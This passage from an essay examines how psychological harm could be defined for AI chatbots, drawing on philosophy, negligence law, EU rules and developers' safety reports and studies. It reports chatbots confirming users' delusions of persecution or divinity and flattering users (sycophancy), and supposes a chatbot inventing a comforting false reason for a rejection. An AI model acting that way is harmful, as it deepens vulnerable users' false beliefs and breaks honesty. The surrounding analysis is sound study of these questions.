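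Wren-Lewis and Alexandrova accept most of this criticism of well-being but reject Boorse's alternative. They say it lacks a list of mental functions and gives no practical guidance about what to treat or prevent. They also point out that the diagnostic manuals contain value judgements, in phrases such as "clinically significant", so anyone who defines mental health as the absence of diagnosable illness takes on those judgements.

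They propose that mental health consists of "the psychological preconditions of pursuing any conception of the good life". Like Hanser's basic goods, these are things people need for almost any life they might choose. This definition is much less demanding than the World Health Organization's and should be easier for people with different values to accept. As a standard of harm, it would cover leaving someone too anxious to make decisions, but it would not clearly cover the mother's day of grief, because she could soon pursue her life as before.

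### Norms of experience

A newer proposal bases its standard on what mental illness is like for the person who has it. In *Mental Illness*, Downey (2026) builds on the psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs's distinction between two ways of experiencing one's body. In the *being-body* mode, people act through their bodies without thinking about them, as a practised pianist does. In the *having-a-body* mode, they observe their bodies as objects. A pianist who keeps hitting a wrong note can usefully switch to this second mode for a while, correct the finger, and then stop thinking about it again.

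According to Fuchs, mental illness involves a vicious circle in which a person who attends to every step of an action can no longer do it smoothly, and so attends to it even more closely. Downey connects this with research on *flow*, the state of being completely absorbed in an activity. Downey argues that flow is necessary for subjective well-being and that people in the having-a-body mode can't experience it, and concludes that being trapped in that mode is a mental illness. By this test schizophrenia is an illness and homosexuality isn't, a difference Downey thinks the rival theories fail to explain.

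The account has the advantage of needing no evolutionary history. Downey also denies merely assuming which conditions are illnesses, citing studies across cultures that support the importance of flow. But evidence that people find flow rewarding doesn't show that everyone needs it to live well. And if flow counts as healthy because it is good for people, the definition of health again depends on well-being.

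Flow would also be a risky target for an AI system. A gambler at a slot machine may be happily absorbed while losing the rent money. Downey considers the objection that some obviously ill states seem to involve flow, but a gambler can be harmed without being ill. The account handles humiliation better, because humiliation makes people painfully self-conscious, although someone humiliated for one afternoon is far from permanently trapped.

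### Psychological harm in a mind that works normally

If a manager reads out an employee's mistakes to the whole office, the employee feels ashamed. Shame is a normal response to this, and feeling nothing would probably be unusual, so the humiliation harms the employee without any sign of dysfunction.

Manipulation often depends on a mind that works normally. Flattery doesn't work on a person who is indifferent to praise, and an app that sells things to lonely users in the evening relies on their normal wish for company. A system that checked only whether its users' minds were working properly would detect no harm when it manipulated them in these ways.

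Deception is a better case for the defender, who could say that it makes people's beliefs fail at their function of representing the world. But a man fooled by a perfect forgery has nothing wrong with his eyes or his judgement. He believes what any normal person would believe from the same evidence. A deceived person may also feel fine. A man who confides for a year in a computer program that he believes is a woman, and never finds out, may sleep better than before.

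Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, describe a less familiar kind of harm, *hermeneutic harm*, which is the pain of being unable, for a long time, to make sense of something that has happened in one's life. In one of their examples, a company immediately rejects a very well-qualified job applicant. It tells him that an AI system made the decision from a huge number of weighted data points, and that nobody can say which ones mattered.

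On this account, people make sense of events by comparing what happened with what they expected. If the two don't fit, they can revise their view of the event or their expectations. The applicant could decide that he was a weaker candidate than he thought, or that the system was unfair, but he has no information to favour either conclusion. For Rebera and colleagues, the pain can follow even if the system worked exactly as its designers intended, without bias or mistakes.

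This is hard to describe as a mental dysfunction. The applicant is searching for a reason, as people normally do, but there is none to find. He is like a man with a healthy gut and nothing to eat. If he broods for years, he may develop a dysfunction, but the harm would have begun before then.

An explanation doesn't always help. In another example, a bank rejects a business owner's loan application and sends her a report on the decision, but the report is an enormous data file that she can't read. The bank's technicians show her many of the factors the model used, but can't tell her how much any part of her application mattered. Rebera and colleagues think people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, such as why the bank refused the loan instead of granting it.

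The examples are invented, so they don't show how often AI decisions cause such pain or how severe it is. But such pain also occurs without AI. Rebera and colleagues cite research on the families of murder victims in unsolved cases, who grieved longer when the justice system limited what they could find out.

Rebera and colleagues say that when a person tries to make sense of an event, the truth of an account matters less than its coherence and its fit with what the person already believes. A chatbot trying to prevent this harm could therefore comfort the rejected applicant with an invented reason. It would relieve one psychological harm by deceiving him, and under a standard of mental functioning the deception wouldn't count against it.

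### Courts and the recognised psychiatric illness

Courts have used something close to the biological definition. In several countries, a person who sues someone for negligently causing mental injury must show a *recognised psychiatric illness*. Grief, fear and distress aren't enough, however painful.

The main reason for the rule is the fear of *indeterminate liability*, meaning that nobody could tell in advance how many people a defendant might have to pay. News of a fall from a broken railing may upset a whole town, even though only the people who fell were injured. Requiring an illness limits the number of claims and spares judges from deciding how severe distress must be to warrant compensation.

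In *Saadati v Moorhead* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada rejected the rule that plaintiffs must prove a recognised illness to be compensated for mental injury. The plaintiff had been in road accidents. According to Mondaq's *Physical and mental injury equal under the law*, the trial judge found no physical injury but awarded him $100,000 for mental injury, because friends and family testified that his personality had changed. The court of appeal reversed the award because no expert had testified that he had a recognised illness, but the Supreme Court restored it.

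The court's main argument was that mental and physical injuries should be treated equally. A plaintiff with a physical injury doesn't have to prove a particular diagnostic label, and the judges saw no good reason to demand one for mental injury, according to the digest in Law Times. They thought the ordinary rules of negligence were enough to prevent indeterminate liability. Justice Brown's list of these rules, quoted by Hawes (2017) in *Mental Injury and Negligence Law*, requires that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage both in fact and in law.

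Plaintiffs must still show a disturbance that is serious, prolonged and more than ordinary emotional upset, as Mondaq's *Supreme Court Of Canada Puts Insurers On Notice In Saadati v Moorhead* explains. Expert evidence can help to prove this but isn't necessary. York University's *SCC Makes Promising Move Towards Destigmatizing Mental Harm* (2017) contrasts the decision with the approach of courts in the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Australia, and raises the concern that the decision could bring back the problem of indeterminate liability.

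The evidence the trial judge relied on bears on the biological proposal because it compared the plaintiff with his own earlier self. Nobody needed to know what is normal for human beings to see that he had changed for the worse, just as nobody would need to know this to see that a robot had injured a worker's hand. The phrase "ordinary emotional upset" does set a general norm, but that norm concerns how much upset people must tolerate from each other, which no theory of mental modules could determine.

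The older rule doesn't test for dysfunction either. If Wakefield and Horwitz are right that symptom checklists classify ordinary sadness as illness, some people diagnosed with a recognised illness have no dysfunction. A psychiatrist's diagnosis is only a proxy for dysfunction, as pain was for injury in the experiments with robots.

### Two European rules for AI

The EU has recently adopted two laws that treat psychological harm differently. The first, the *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024), makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't at fault, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member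 states to put it into national law.

The directive covers death and personal injury, "including medically recognised damage to psychological health". An explanatory paragraph, which refers to the ICD as a guide, adds that a medical professional must certify the damage and that it must affect the victim's general state of health and potentially require treatment. Discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses don't by themselves make a manufacturer liable. The directive excludes "information" from its definition of a product, so lawyers may argue over whether a chatbot's harmful advice is defective software or just information.

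The second law is the AI Act. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, if four things are true:

1. Somebody has put the system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system uses such a technique.
3. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by making them appreciably less able to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently from how they otherwise would have.
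4. This causes someone *significant harm*, or is reasonably likely to.

These conditions don't include a diagnosis. In its February 2025 guidelines, the Commission interprets significant harm as including physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that the guidelines aren't binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

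| Rule | Psychological harm that counts | What else limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence in the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Australia | A recognised psychiatric illness | The defendant must have been negligent |
| Negligence in Canada since 2017 | A serious, prolonged disturbance beyond ordinary upset | The defendant must have been negligent |
| EU product liability | Medically recognised damage to psychological health | The product must be defective |
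| Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act | Significant psychological harm, with no diagnosis required | The system must manipulate or deceive, and so change a decision |

Where the law defines harm broadly, it restricts the rule in some other way. The Canadian court could drop the requirement of a diagnosis because plaintiffs still have to prove negligence. The AI Act has a broad notion of harm but prohibits only a narrow range of conduct, and the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* call for a narrow reading because the fines are so high, up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The product liability directive, under which a manufacturer can be liable without fault, defines psychological harm strictly. A bare instruction to an AI system to avoid harm has none of these other limits, so only the definition of harm can restrict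 what it covers.

Article 5 requires harm beyond the manipulation itself. If an app manipulates a lonely user into spending her savings, the financial loss can count as significant harm even if her mental health is unaffected. That loss alone would give her no claim under the product liability directive. The mother who was wrongly told that her son had died would probably get nothing under any of the four rules, because she had no illness, her grief lasted a day, and the software made a mistake without manipulating her. She could still have been harmed, since these rules settle who should pay or what to prohibit.

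### What a diagnostic threshold gains and loses

Requiring a diagnosis makes the law more predictable. A company can look up which conditions might make it liable, and two judges with the same medical report are more likely to agree. The requirement also screens out trivial claims easily, since most people who were only briefly upset won't be diagnosed with a disorder.

But requiring a diagnosis leaves some serious suffering uncompensated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people bring claims and 400 of them have been seriously harmed. If 300 of those 400 have a diagnosis, and so do 60 of the other 600, the rule compensates 360 people, including 60 who weren't seriously harmed, and gives nothing to 100 who were. Some of those 100 may lack a diagnosis only because they couldn't afford a psychiatrist. The rule also makes the law depend on the diagnostic manuals, so the outcome of the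 widow's claim after nine months could depend on which manual the court consults.

A threshold of diagnosable illness is less useful to an AI system than to a court, because a court looks back at damage that doctors have had time to assess, while a chatbot has to decide what to write before anyone has been hurt. Under that threshold, humiliating users would not count as harm unless it made them ill. But counting every upset as harm would prevent the chatbot from ever telling anyone about a bad test result.

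The Canadian threshold avoids both extremes and is probably the best starting point of the four. A developer would still have to decide how much upset is ordinary, which depends on the culture and on whether a remark is a joke among friends or an insult from a stranger. The system would also need enough information about a user to detect a lasting change, like the one the plaintiff's friends and family noticed.

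## What do chatbot developers count as psychological harm?

Chatbot companies have already had to decide what counts as psychological harm, because distressed people write to their models every day. Some of their categories come from psychiatry and fit the biological proposal fairly well. Others concern how a person ought to relate to a chatbot and match no diagnosis.

### OpenAI's three categories

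OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company retrained ChatGPT to handle three kinds of conversation better. It also estimates how common each kind was:

| Category | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Signs of suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
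| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If the 2025 rates still held, about 700,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.5 million would fall into each of the other two groups. Some people would be in more than one group.

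OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low rates a lot. Suppose 7 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 1 in 1,000 other users. Of 10,000 users, it would flag about 6 correctly and 10 wrongly, so an uncorrected count would give more than double the true rate.

Of the categories, psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality, fits the biological proposal best. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes that aircraft are targeting him, stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. Most people would consider it a fact rather than a matter of opinion that something has gone wrong in his mind. The recommended reply tells him that no aircraft can do this, offers calming exercises and suggests talking to a professional or a friend.

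Suicide belongs on the list for a different reason. The harm to prevent is death, which is a harm under the biological proposal whatever the person's mental state. Someone may plan suicide after a bankruptcy or a terminal diagnosis without having a mental disorder, and a chatbot shouldn't have to determine whether they have one before it responds carefully.

Depression doesn't have its own category, although it is much more common than psychosis. OpenAI explains that its work on suicide already covered the most acute depression. The company was looking for emergencies, so a chatbot that left a user miserable for months but not suicidal could fall outside all three categories.

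### What the clinicians judged

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI by writing ideal answers, analysing and rating the models' answers or advising on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared over 1,800 answers from a new version of GPT-5 and from earlier models. Depending on the category, they found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the new version than from the older GPT-4o.

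The clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time. How impressive that is depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. A common correction is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two clinicians agree on 74 per cent of answers, their agreement corrected for chance depends on how often they reject answers. If each rejects half, they would agree half of the time by chance, and the corrected figure is 0.48. If each rejects a fifth, chance agreement rises to 68 per cent, and the corrected figure falls to about 0.19. OpenAI describes the reliability as "fair".

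The clinicians graded answers and did not diagnose users or check whether anyone got worse. OpenAI's working standard is therefore a standard of conduct, which lists what good and bad replies do. The company can train a model to meet this standard and can check compliance from a transcript, without knowing what happened to the user afterwards. In an automated test on difficult mental health conversations, compliance rose from 27 per cent for the previous GPT-5 to 92 per cent for the new one. But we can't tell from the test how many users were better off as a result.

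### Emotional reliance

OpenAI looks for signs of emotional reliance, which isn't a diagnosis. It means that users have become attached to the model alone and are neglecting other people, their duties or themselves as a result.

A woman and a widower might each talk to ChatGPT for two hours every evening and be equally fond of it. If she has stopped returning her sister's calls, while he had nobody to call in the first place, OpenAI's definition applies more clearly to her because only she has neglected a relationship.

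Neither of them necessarily has a mental dysfunction. People normally grow attached to whoever listens to them kindly, and a chatbot can trigger the same attachment. A defender of the biological proposal could say that a dependent user, like a person with an addiction, has lost control of her behaviour. That may be true of someone who can't get through a morning without asking the chatbot whether to shower or eat first. It is less convincing as a claim about everyone who shows what OpenAI calls "potentially heightened" attachment.

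In OpenAI's other example, a user says that he likes talking to AI more than to real people. In the recommended reply, the chatbot thanks him and says it is there to add to what people give him, not replace it. This may be good advice, but it rests on a view about what kind of companionship is good for people, and that view doesn't come from psychiatry.

### The categories in 2026

OpenAI has since made emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide part of its standard safety tests. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card (safety report) for two new models, describes tests in which a second AI system played difficult users in long conversations and graders checked every reply. The larger model complied with policy in 98.1 per cent of replies on mental health, 96.1 per cent on emotional reliance and 90.1 per cent on self-harm. The self-harm score was significantly lower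 than the previous model's 96.7 per cent, but OpenAI saw no such decline when it tried the new model with real users.

A small failure rate per reply can add up over a long conversation. If each reply on emotional reliance complied with a probability of 0.961, independently of the others, the chance that all of 20 replies complied would be

0.961²⁰ ≈ 0.45

More than half of such conversations would then contain at least one bad reply. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that share. OpenAI also designed the test to be harder than ordinary use.

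The rules on relationships have also become more explicit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. With users under 18, it must also refuse romantic roleplay and avoid presenting itself as a substitute for real-world relationships.

Products may not follow such rules. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the teenagers' version of ChatGPT an unacceptable risk, after testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after its launch. OpenAI had promised less "friend"-like behaviour and alerts to parents about dangerous chats. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, but received no alerts.

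Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tests for similar emergencies under the heading of "user wellbeing". It sorts test messages about suicide and self-harm into clearly concerning requests, harmless ones (such as questions about prevention research), and ambiguous ones (such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress). In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that answers about suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects. It largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions that Claude receives on its website, and said it was working on a fix in training.

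In an August 2026 test, Transluce, an outside research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. The simulated users were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises than older ones, but still sometimes struggled with requests such as stories or roleplay about suicide. A user who makes such a request may be a novelist or may be in danger, and a list of symptoms does little to help the chatbot tell which.

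Emergencies are a small part of what people bring to chatbots, but most existing tests concentrate on them. Partly for that reason, OpenAI worked with more than 80 licensed experts to build MentalHealthBench, which also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships. OpenAI lists "respect for people's agency" among the things such conversations require. A user who asks how to deal with her mother may have no dysfunction, so a good answer has to meet a standard other than preventing dysfunction.

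### Disempowerment without dysfunction

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from Anthropic, propose such a standard. On their definition, a conversation disempowers people to the extent that it does any of the following:

1. It makes their beliefs about reality less accurate.
2. It leads them to value judgements that aren't true to their own values.
3. It leads them to act in ways that don't fit their values.

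They say explicitly that disempowerment is about what happens to people, not their capacities. In their example, someone who cares about a forest but is short of time asks a chatbot to write her public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her position, the chatbot has disempowered her, though she is as able as ever to write her own. Under the biological proposal, this would not count as harm, because her mind works exactly as it did before.

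Sharma and colleagues applied the definition to 1.5 million conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they used AI models rather than human reviewers to read the conversations. One model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of distortion. Transcripts seldom show what a person truly values, so the ratings mostly concern the *potential* for distortion.

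Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The severe rates for values and actions were lower, but each was above 1 in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

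They also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (roughly 720) and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent (roughly 270). Some of these users had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude wrote, and regretted it at once. A typical reaction was "It wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret a message don't always come back to tell the chatbot.

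The ratings are approximate. More than 95 per cent of them were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that the human didn't rate "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

More seriously, the measurement departs from the definition. By the definition, relying on someone else's judgement is harmless if it leads to beliefs, judgements and actions that suit the person. But the raters couldn't see whether it did, so they looked for reliance itself. A user who says she trusts only the AI's ethical guidance counts as a severe case, though a devout woman who trusted her priest in the same way might be living entirely by her own values. Kingma's point about measurement applies here too. A definition can let people decide their own values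 even when the rule for applying it favours people who make up their own minds.

If Claude confidently calls a user's partner "abusive" without helping the user work out her own view, that also counts towards distorted value judgements. This criticism is often fair, because Claude has heard only one side. But if the partner hits her, the word is accurate, and asking her to reflect on her values could delay her getting help. Sharma and colleagues accept that safety should come before empowerment in an acute crisis.

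### Conversations that users liked

Asking users whether a conversation was good for them may not be an adequate substitute for these definitions. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a larger share of thumbs up than average.

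The results differed once a distortion had actually happened. Users who had acted against their own values gave far fewer thumbs up than average, while those who had adopted false beliefs gave more than average. This makes sense, because people can regret a message they sent, but they have no reason to object to a false belief they still think is true.

The ratings are a good reason not to define psychological harm as whatever users complain about, especially since developers have used such ratings to train their models. They don't prove that people prefer to be misled, because a chatbot that agrees with everything may simply be more pleasant to talk to. Users also rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same message.

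### A four-week trial

Transcripts also can't show what a month of conversations does to a person. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, tried to find out in an experiment by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person at random to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking with three kinds of topic:

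- text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice
- any topic the participant liked, a set personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or a set impersonal topic such as how history shaped technology.

The researchers measured four outcomes with questionnaires: loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and *problematic use*, which means compulsive use with bad consequences.

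On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but saw slightly less of other people. Whether that is an improvement depends on which change matters more. A developer who took typical sociability as the norm would call it a decline, even though the participants may have felt better. The study can't show that ChatGPT caused either change, because every participant used it and the season or the holidays could have had the same effect.

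People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent, more prone to problematic use and less sociable than others who had started at the same level. The associations were statistically clear but small, and they don't establish that long use was the cause, since the researchers didn't assign how long each person used it. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to ChatGPT more.

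The random assignment gives better evidence about chatbot design. For the same amount of time spent, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than free conversation did, but less dependent. The same design choice can therefore reduce dependence and increase loneliness, so a developer who wants to reduce "psychological harm" has to decide which to reduce.

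Adjusting for time, as in "with equal time spent", weakens even these comparisons. People talked to the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, versus 4.4 minutes for text. If longer use does cause loneliness, then part of the engaging voice's effect comes from keeping people talking. Adjusting for time removes that part, which would make the engaging voice look better than it is.

It is also unclear whether any of the four outcomes measures dysfunction. Loneliness is a normal response to being alone, much as grief is a normal response to a death. The dependence scale comes closest, because severe dependence resembles addiction. But a week into the study, participants averaged only 1.45 on the 1-to-5 scale, so the trial included few severely dependent people.

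### Delusions that a chatbot confirms

Some people have developed delusions during long exchanges with chatbots, or become more convinced of delusions they already had. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Østergaard and colleagues that links long conversations with AI to delusional beliefs and real-world harm. Their own data include conversations in which Claude confirmed over dozens of exchanges that family members, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user. Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED". In other conversations, it agreed that the user was a prophet or a divine being. Claude mostly agreed with what users already believed and seldom made up the false claims itself.

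A report on a single patient can establish what the chatbot wrote, when the delusion appeared and what the patient did next. But doctors write up the striking cases, so these reports can't show how often this happens. They usually can't show that the chatbot caused the delusion either, because a person who is becoming psychotic may look for someone to agree with them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million people talk to a chatbot for hours each day and that 3 in 10,000 of them would develop psychosis within a year anyway. That makes 3,000 people a year with new delusions and long chat histories, even if the chatbot has no effect. To find an effect, researchers would have to compare the rate of psychosis among heavy users with that among similar people who don't use chatbots. Such evidence is scarce. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) reports that a 2026 review of 119 papers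 on the mental health harms of chatbots found that it remains unclear how often sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, occurs or how it affects users.

Developers don't have to wait for that evidence, because a chatbot that confirms an existing delusion can make it last longer or persuade the user to act on it. Some of the users in the Claude data ended relationships or lost money because of what they had come to believe, and most of them still believed it when the conversation ended.

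The biological proposal handles cases of delusion well. A user who thinks he is a prophet may be delighted with a chatbot that agrees, so a standard based on his approval would count the conversation as a success. A standard based on mental functioning would count it as a harm if it worsened his delusion.

The proposal works less well for ordinary false beliefs, because a chatbot can talk a healthy man into a conspiracy theory without damaging his mind. Sharma and colleagues can count both this and delusions as harm, because their standard is whether a person's beliefs are accurate. That standard relies less on psychiatry, but it requires the developer to decide what is true, which is easy when someone believes aircraft are stealing his thoughts and much harder when the belief is political.

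### Whose idea of good company?

Developers' standards can conflict outside emergencies. A man of fifty might decide, after thinking it over, that he prefers an evening with a chatbot to an evening with friends. If his attachment looks exclusive, OpenAI wants its model to encourage connection with other people. Sharma and colleagues treat attachment as a warning sign rather than a harm in itself, and hold that an AI risks disempowering a user if it replaces his value judgements with its own, "however well-intentioned". OpenAI's approach gives more weight to human relationships, while theirs gives more weight to the man's right to decide how to live. No fact about how human minds normally work would settle which should come first.

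The autistic users Wohn and colleagues interviewed would probably disagree about this too. A reminder that people deserve connection with others might help a user who avoids company out of fear, but it might sound like one more demand to act normal to a user who finds company exhausting and has arranged her life accordingly.

There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's rule that doesn't depend on what is normal. A company can change or withdraw a chatbot overnight, and a chatbot can't drive anyone to hospital, so a person who relies on one alone is taking a risk. The company also profits from use, which is a reason to forbid its product from encouraging dependence, even if some users would welcome it. The stricter rules for teenagers are even easier to defend, because most people think a fifteen-year-old shouldn't yet make such choices alone. These arguments appeal to prudence, fairness and responsibility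 for the young, which are values many people share but not findings about mental function.

A chatbot could compare a user's life with his own past instead of with a typical person's life, as the Canadian trial judge did with the accident victim. A man who used to see friends every week but stopped after he began talking to a chatbot has lost something that a lifelong recluse hasn't. The chatbot would need information from many conversations to detect the change. OpenAI has begun to combine signals of risk across conversations, but only for self-harm and harm to others. Extending this work to friendships would mean keeping a record of users' social lives, which many users might consider a harm in itself.

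The chatbot can also ask the user why he prefers AI to people. OpenAI's recommended reply ends with a question about what makes these conversations feel easier or better. If he answers that people frighten him, the chatbot has a reason to suggest help, but it has much less reason to try to change how he spends his evenings if he says he sees enough people at work.
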